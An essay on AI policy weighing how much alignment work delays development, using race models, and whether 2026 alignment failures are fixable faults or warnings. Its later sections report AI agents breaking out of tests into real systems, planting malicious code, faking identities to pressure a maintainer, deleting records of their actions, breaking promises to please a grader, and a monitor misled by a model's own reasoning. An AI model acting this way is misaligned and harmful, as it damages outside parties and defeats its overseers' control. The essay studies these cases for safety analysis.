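Evidence about nuclear deterrents will be the hardest to get, because a navy that learned to track its rival's submarines would keep this secret. Outsiders could instead watch how nuclear states behave. A state that suddenly builds many more missiles, moves them more often or gives its commanders more freedom to launch without orders may believe its deterrent is in danger. That belief may be wrong, and those measures would make an accidental war more likely.

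## How much alignment work delays development

People who want to win a race to superintelligence and people who want to call it off often both assume that alignment work slows development. Whether a lead of a few months leaves enough time for that work depends on how long the delay is. A developer may have to spend money and computing power on alignment, release a model later, withhold some of its abilities, or halt training. The resulting delays range from days to years, so a claim that the burden of safety is small or ruinous means little until we know which of these measures it refers to.

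### Alexander's estimate of what safety laws cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), Scott Alexander estimated how much safety laws would set the United States back in its competition with China. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal. These mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if they could.

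Alexander estimated yearly budgets of $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models. He allowed $25 million for testing at large companies, which pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most 0.1% of the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that 1% was more realistic, because most of the cost came from complexity, staff and delay. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

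Alexander takes the American advantage over China in computing power to be tenfold, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. If the laws make training 2% more expensive, the same money buys a training run about 9.8 times the size of China's (10/1.02). On a logarithmic scale, a 2% increase is about 0.86% of a tenfold increase, so the laws would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

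Chip exports matter far more than safety laws. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing sales of advanced chips could cut this to about twice as much. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from tenfold to twofold is 70% of a factor of ten, which is equivalent to losing eight to 17 months, about 80 times the time lost to the safety laws. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety laws say they fear China but also support these exports.

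His estimate depends heavily on the 1% figure, which comes from informal remarks by unnamed staff. The cost of training is uncertain too. A run of 10^26 operations, Kaplan's ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would cost about $140 million if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Spending $25 million on testing would then add 18%. But developers also spend heavily on experiments, and one testing team can serve several models, so it is better to compare testing costs with a developer's whole research budget than with the cost of one training run.

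### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that no organization can keep safety work separate from its other work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He also expects safety rules to deter some of the young researchers labs want to hire, and to multiply as financial rules did after 2008.

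A continuing slowdown could indeed delay development much more than a one-time delay would. If coordination made all of a developer's research 10% slower, the developer would lose about five weeks every year and use up a 93-day lead in two and a half years. But Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown, and he concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers are worth the slowdown they cause. On hiring, one of his readers replied that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted developers to build AGI with care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

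Krishnan thinks the answer depends on the rule and on the kind of race. If AI improves itself and China is close behind, every month matters. If AI improves itself but the United States has a durable advantage in computing power, even a six-month delay might be acceptable, as long as the quality of models matters more than their deployment. Alexander acknowledges that stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China overcomes its chip shortage in the 2030s.

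### What developers paid in 2026

Alexander expected outside audits to be among the next demands. Within a year, in September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. There is better evidence about how much computing power monitoring takes. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company then introduced. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which is ten times Alexander's 2%, though it applies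 only to the work that OpenAI monitors.

Overheads like this can fall quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a version that had 3.5% of the previous system's overhead and refused 0.05% of ordinary queries. If the previous overhead was still 23.7%, the new one is below 1%. These filters prevent misuse rather than misalignment, but they also use a detector that needs little compute to decide when to run one that needs more, so the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring may fall too.

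Safety research can also use computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows that this doesn't delay new capabilities. In his scenario of an 18-month takeoff, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. These numbers depend on assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so they are illustrations rather than predictions. The developer loses revenue, and a company that needs that revenue to buy chips could be delayed later.

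Taking computing power from capability research delays development less than we might expect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that research speed depends on the square root of computing power and that the supply of chips keeps growing. Under these assumptions, cutting capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, moving 5% of all computing power from capability research to safety, which would double safety's share, adds about 18 days.

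Holding back a finished model delays its release by weeks or months. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. It released the model about three weeks after the planned date. Anthropic's current delay is twice as long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such delays can lose customers to less cautious competitors. In Gan's model of three evenly matched developers, arriving six weeks late reduces a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to about 31%. But Gan chose how much arriving early matters in the model to fit an assumed racing speed, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

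A developer may also give up a capability altogether. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that OpenAI called off the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Customers have to wait until a better model passes the tests, but OpenAI keeps what it learned from training this one.

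A halt in training is potentially the largest source of delay, though OpenAI's halt in summer 2026 was only partial. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On August 7, it also required researchers to run the Astra model only in more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power they used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed, which implies that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers could therefore keep working, but did less training on the most important model.

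A halt by every developer would last much longer. In Gan's scenario, a common speed limit that best served the developers' joint interests would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69. No developer would lose its place because of the 51-month delay, since they would all arrive together. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

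| Kind of cost | Example | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Laws that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days |
| Money and computing power | Doubling safety research at the expense of capability research, in Gan's scenario | 18 days |
| Later release | OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Later release | Anthropic's next frontier model | At least 6 weeks |
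| Capability given up | GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor passes the tests |
| Halt by one developer | OpenAI's partial pause | 2 weeks, but longer for its largest run |
| Halt by all developers | Common speed limit, in Gan's scenario | 51 months |

The longest delay in the table is about 500 times the shortest. Someone who opposes a testing law because a pause would lose the race is confusing the delay from one measure with the delay from another, and so is someone who supports a pause because testing causes little delay.

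### How alignment work can save time

Krishnan regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that developers might call "product", since customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't invent facts. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model it had trained on human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. Giving the full-sized model the same kind of training took less than 2% of the computing power used for its original training. Krishnan also thinks Chinese products are worse than the models behind them, because Chinese developers do less than Western ones to make their models pleasant to use.

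Security that stops an AI from hacking its way out of a data center also helps keep spies out. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and that chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Krishnan replies that labs already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. This security benefit would grow if theft became a bigger threat, as Lifland and colleagues expect once AI can do research.

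Preventing accidents saves time too. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Precautions that take six days and would prevent a two-week pause save time on average if the chance of such an accident without them is more than about 43%. If they take three days, the chance only has to be more than about 21%. A worse accident could set back the whole industry, and Alexander compares the likely reaction to what happened to aviation after the September 11 attacks. But a careless competitor's accident can still delay a careful company, so rules that bind every developer prevent more of these delays than one company's precautions.

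### The race to the precipice

A developer may skip even precautions that cause little delay if it fears that a rival will skip them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

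Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

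- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with about that probability, so its expected payoff is almost *s* − Δ.

The follower has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the formula in the paper.

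With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and almost 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2. The last column of the table below gives the average risk, calculated with the paper's formula, for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

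| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with that lead | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |

The formula gives the safest outcome that competition allows. When enmity is below 1, the leader's safety could be as low as Δ if the follower takes fewer precautions than its interests justify and the leader has to match it.

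Enmity is low when teams think AI is an ordinary technology, because the runner-up can copy the winner and share many of the benefits. If they think winning is decisive, the runner-up expects that it may lose everything, so enmity is high. Believing that winning is decisive is enough to reduce safety, even if the belief is false. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States leads, the safety of its AI therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory, and American speeches about winning the race could make American AI more dangerous by increasing that fear.

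Enmity also depends on what the follower expects the winner to do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Such a promise could lower enmity even if AI were decisive, as long as rivals believed it.

The model measures a lead in units of safety, so we can estimate Δ by dividing the lead in days by the number of days that complete precautions would take. If they took six weeks, a 93-day lead would be worth about 2.2, and the leader could take every precaution even at enmity 1. If they took 15 months, the same lead would be worth 0.2. Nobody knows how long complete precautions would take for a superintelligence. If Alexander's few days were enough, even a bitter race with China would leave time for them. Two American companies that are two weeks apart would be in more danger, since Δ would be only about 0.33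 if precautions took six weeks.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams at enmity 0.5 and the same range of capabilities as in the table, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions. Adding teams also raises the risk when capabilities are public. At enmity 1, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

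But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. So being able to see that a rival has stopped makes restraint possible, even though knowing that it is close may encourage recklessness.

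Their results also depend on trust. If each firm thinks the other is probably a "crazy type" that never stops, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at this level of trust, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe that hits everyone harms a player just as much when its rival causes it, so it cancels out when the player compares going first with going second. This reasoning applies if somebody is certain to go ahead. If one player's decision to stop leads the other to stop too, then stopping prevents the catastrophe, and it no longer cancels out.

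Helping a safer developer can backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often made the outcome safer, but subsidizing a slightly more safety-conscious one could make it more dangerous. This may be because the subsidy helps a runner-up catch up with the leader. In Armstrong's model, reducing that gap from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the leader's safety by half.

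In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a more decisive race is more dangerous, although the prize is commercial leadership, not control of the world. With three laboratories, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 49% if arriving early matters half as much, and rises to 81% if being early matters twice as much. Gan expects the White House Accord to do little about this risk, because audits don't reduce what each company gains from speed.

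The models differ on whether better alignment research would slow the race. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same speed. But they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. In their model, AI is dangerous only when it is more advanced than safety research can handle, so faster safety research shortens the time a leader has to pause. They also find that firms are less likely to hold back when they can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

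## Whether today's alignment failures are faults to fix or warnings

How much delay to accept for alignment work depends partly on what today's failures imply about later systems. If AI is an ordinary technology, those implications largely decide how much alignment matters. A misbehaving model may be a faulty product that testing, liability and regulation will fix, much as they made steamboat boilers safer. Or its misbehavior may be a warning that training does not reliably give systems the aims their developers intend. That problem would do little harm while systems are weak but become dangerous as they grow more capable.

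### Four tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and the task of finding secret text on a target computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking.

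In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked a login that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it recognized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

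OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other developers have had similar cases. Newport recounts in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that Meta announced one of its agents had entered servers without permission by exploiting a flaw in an outside service.

In July Anthropic called its first three cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. By September it instead thought the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to cause harm in order to finish a task, which it calls recklessness.

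Two experiments on Mythos 5 support this judgment. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. In the second, researchers returned to the moment before the model settled on its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of attempts, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often, about 45% of the time. It abandoned the plan only when a line of text stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

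Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cases and no goal beyond the assigned task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

Some other cases did involve deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, spread across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In OpenAI's Hugging Face case, some agents tried to delete records of what they had done, according to PBS's *Artificial intelligence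 agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*.

### The case for calling them product faults

Many of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport argues that most AI systems that perform at or above human level are predictable and controllable, so more powerful AI does not inevitably lead to such incidents.

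Better engineering would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, since an isolated computer can't attack anyone. But poor engineering doesn't fully explain the British case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers there gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model would still be expected not to invent false identities, as an employee with internet access would be.

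*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the Hugging Face breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 10% of the computers on the internet. Within weeks, the worm led to the first emergency response team for computer security. The comparison supports learning from accidents, but a wider network of such teams wasn't built until about 2005, and the article concedes that there isn't that much time for AI.

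The best evidence that today's alignment failures are repairable faults is that newer models behave better. Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer can lower such rates just by training against a known failure, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning had also declined across its models before the company began tracking the problem closely. This suggests its general improvements to training had helped.

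Ordinary product safeguards help too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software.

### Models that aim to please their grader

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its answers, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which aim the model has from its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

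The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, but not how any AI had behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. If the first copy then tried to finish tasks at all costs more often than the second, the model was following the grader.

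They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
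| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether the late version had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers also tested the models on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and on conflicts between other authorities. The models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little. So the late version had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

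The 9% figure is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a developer can train a model to be honest by rewarding honesty. But this works only if the grader can recognize dishonesty and the model expects to be graded. It may fail on work that people can't check, where alignment would matter most.

The study is limited to one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The run left out safety training, so the results don't show how the version of o3 that customers used would have behaved. Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it did worse with a model trained to please users.

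The Hugging Face case suggests that guesses about a grader can affect what agents do outside such experiments. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own grader didn't check this, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores.

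### Whether badly behaved systems fail early

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip thought experiment by arguing that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this account. The models failed in tests, the failures could be traced to particular companies, and those companies changed how they train and monitor their models.

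But a test protects people only if someone notices the failure. Anthropic's incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, months after releasing the finished model. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related outage in July didn't understand how serious the problem was, and the company restarted its tests within days. The breach of Hugging Face came after that restart.

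An AI's good behavior in one setting can also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, because they had never combined an unsolvable hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks (198 of 898) in the test that led to the breach, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board. An agent that behaves well on solvable tasks may therefore behave very differently when it gets stuck.

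Even the right test can miss a fault if testers run it too few times. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the British runs. At that average rate, someone who ran the challenge ten times would have had a 43% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

As a task goes on, developers also have to reassess whether they can trust the model. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi criticizes OpenAI for judging the model's intent only at the start, since an agent can gain new abilities during a long task. Anthropic found a similar problem with instructions. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then.

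Commercial pressure can also work against caution. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out those tasks, which would have made the model more reliable.

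Controls outside the model, Narayanan and Kapoor's second line of defense, worked better. A person rejected the malicious code in the British case. The Python repository removed Mythos 5's upload within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. But one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

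The incidents suggest that bad systems don't reliably fail before anyone trusts them, but also that outside defenses can limit the damage, at least from current models. Armed forces that adopt new models within weeks would have less time to discover such faults.

### Present risk and future risk

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports his view that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. But he considers the risk from present models low. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

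These opinions are consistent because he expects the future problem to differ in kind from today's. He has said elsewhere that he would expect developers to succeed if alignment only required training away easily detectable faults. The difficulty would be faults that nobody can detect.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI that may outperform its supervisors, says senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Critics reply, according to Axios, that such warnings raise AI companies' valuations and invite regulation that favors them. The warnings are also hard for outsiders to check. Senior employees know more about unreleased models, but people who fear AI are also more likely to choose a career in alignment, so agreement among alignment researchers is limited evidence. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, so others can't recalculate it.

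*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for Planned Obsolescence by one of the breach's independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Anthropic comes close to treating today's failures as both fixable faults and warnings. It thinks that current training methods can probably correct the specific failures it found, but that nobody knows how to make extremely powerful models robustly aligned.

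### Choosing the work and testing the readings

If the failures are product faults, the most useful alignment work is close to ordinary engineering. Developers should isolate their tests, repair training tasks that reward cheating, and teach models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic tried adding more such training to a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through its development. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Regulators could add incident reporting and make developers liable for harm.

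If the failures are warnings, developers also need ways to find out why a model behaves well. They need more experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues, better methods for examining a model's internal activity, and monitors that a model's own explanations can't mislead. They may also need to delay more capable models until these methods work, which ordinary repairs would rarely require.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk that research could show to be real or not, so they too have reason to want evidence that separates the two readings. Researchers could repeat the grader experiment on several finished models that have had safety training. If the models' honesty no longer depended on what they thought the grader wanted, this would favor the fault reading. If the dependence remained after safety training and grew with each model generation, this would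 favor the warning reading.

Outsiders could also test repaired models in situations their developers had never seen. A model that behaved well only in copies of past incidents would have learned to avoid those incidents and little else. The tests would have to be hard to tell from reality. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Nobody yet knows how often they would do the same after mistaking a real system for a fake one.

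The trend across models is also unclear. Mythos 5 showed more biased reasoning than the earlier Mythos Preview, with an average score of about 4 compared with 2.4, but the even more capable Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.6. If scores keep falling as models improve, the view that these failures are faults to fix will become more plausible. A model that hid its actions from its developers to pursue a goal nobody had given it would be a much stronger warning than anything in Anthropic's four cases. Failing to find such a model would be weaker evidence of safety, because a model that hid its aims well would pass the same tests as one with no hidden aims.

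## How to set priorities when the classification is uncertain

People who are unsure whether AI is ordinary or decisive seem to have a defense against Alexander's charge of inconsistency. An official might think AI is 80% likely to be ordinary and 20% likely to be decisive. She can rank alignment low because AI is probably ordinary, and still fear delay because losing a decisive race would be so harmful. Her beliefs don't contradict each other, because her probabilities add up to one.

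But her priorities don't follow from her beliefs, because she judges alignment as if AI were ordinary, which she thinks likely, and delay as if it were decisive, which she thinks unlikely. She thinks neither matters much if AI is ordinary. Let *A* be the harm that alignment work would prevent if AI is decisive, and *D* the harm that the resulting delay would cause in that case. At her 20% probability that AI is decisive, the expected harms are 0.2*A* and 0.2*D*. The 20% cancels, so she should support the work whenever *A* is larger than *D*. If she lowered the probability to 5%, her reason to fear delay would shrink by the same proportion as her reason to work on alignment.

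She could still rank alignment low if she thought it would be easy even for a decisive AI, since *A* would then be small. She might also think delay is harmful when AI is ordinary, as people who accept Ding's diffusion theory do. But those people mainly fear slow adoption, and alignment work can speed up adoption by making systems more dependable.

### Three policies and two kinds of AI

We can use invented numbers to see how the best policy depends on the chance that AI is decisive. Suppose that if AI is ordinary, racing without alignment work is worth 100 points. In that case, alignment work subtracts 1 point and achieves nothing, an assumption that favors people who doubt its value, and a pause subtracts 10 points.

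If AI is decisive, a future under the country's own aligned AI is worth 100, one under a rival's aligned AI is worth 40, and one where nobody controls the AI is worth 0. A country that races has a 90% chance of being first and a 50% risk of losing control if it is. Alignment work lowers these figures to 80% and 30%. If the rival is first, its risk of losing control is 50% in either case. Advancing with alignment work is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 40, or 60.

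If the country pauses, there is a 50% chance that the rival pauses too. Both sides then have time to make AI safer, and this outcome is worth 90. If the rival doesn't pause, it wins the race. In the table, *p* is the chance that AI is decisive.

| Policy | Value if AI is ordinary | Value if AI is decisive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without alignment work | 100 | 47 | 100 − 53*p* |
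| Advance with alignment work | 99 | 60 | 99 − 39*p* |
| Pause | 90 | 55 | 90 − 35*p* |

Racing is best if *p* is below 1/14 (about 7%), and advancing with alignment work is best above that. The official who says 20% should therefore support alignment work. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Chance of decisive AI above which alignment work is better than racing |
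|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| A rival's victory is as bad as losing control | 8% |
| Alignment work lowers the chance of being first to 60% | 25% |
| Alignment work costs 5 points if AI is ordinary | 28% |
| Alignment work lowers the risk of losing control only to 45% | 50% |
| The risk is 5% without alignment work, for either country, and 1% with it | Never |
| Losing control is worth −1,000 | 0.6% |

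The choice between racing and alignment work depends most on how much danger the alignment work removes. If alignment is easy or the work barely helps, racing can be the best choice even for someone certain that AI is decisive. How much someone fears the rival makes little difference, because the country usually wins under either policy.

Whether to pause depends mainly on how likely the rival is to join in. At a 50% chance, pausing is never best. At 60%, pausing is best when AI is more than 82% likely to be decisive. At 80%, that threshold falls to 36%.

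### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a reliable theory. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for human extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters are guessing.

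Guesses about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put it at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. An expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, at least 100 times the figure from a superforecaster at the 25th. The participants had tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good track record wouldn't show whose estimates of rare dangers to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would greatly exaggerate rare dangers. Yet under a common scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

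A decision may not require a precise probability. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral student who works on AI risk suggests first finding the thresholds at which a decision would change. If the threshold is 7%, an official who estimates 20% and one who estimates 80% should both choose alignment work, without needing to settle their disagreement.

This reply only partly succeeds, because the threshold also depends on guesses. It ranged from 0.6% to never in the examples above, and one of the largest changes came from a moral judgment about how bad losing control would be. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, noting that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives. The calculation is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter than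 for deciding what a government should do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a democratic government has to justify its restrictions to the people they burden, and shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to banning a product because of someone's 10% estimate, but a weaker one to a company using such an estimate to set its own alignment budget. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

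### Why splitting the difference can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that is unsure which side is right is unlikely to succeed by doing some of what each wants, because a defense against one danger can make the other worse. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is ordinary, the main dangers come from people and companies using it for their own ends, and the restriction would give those few companies more power.

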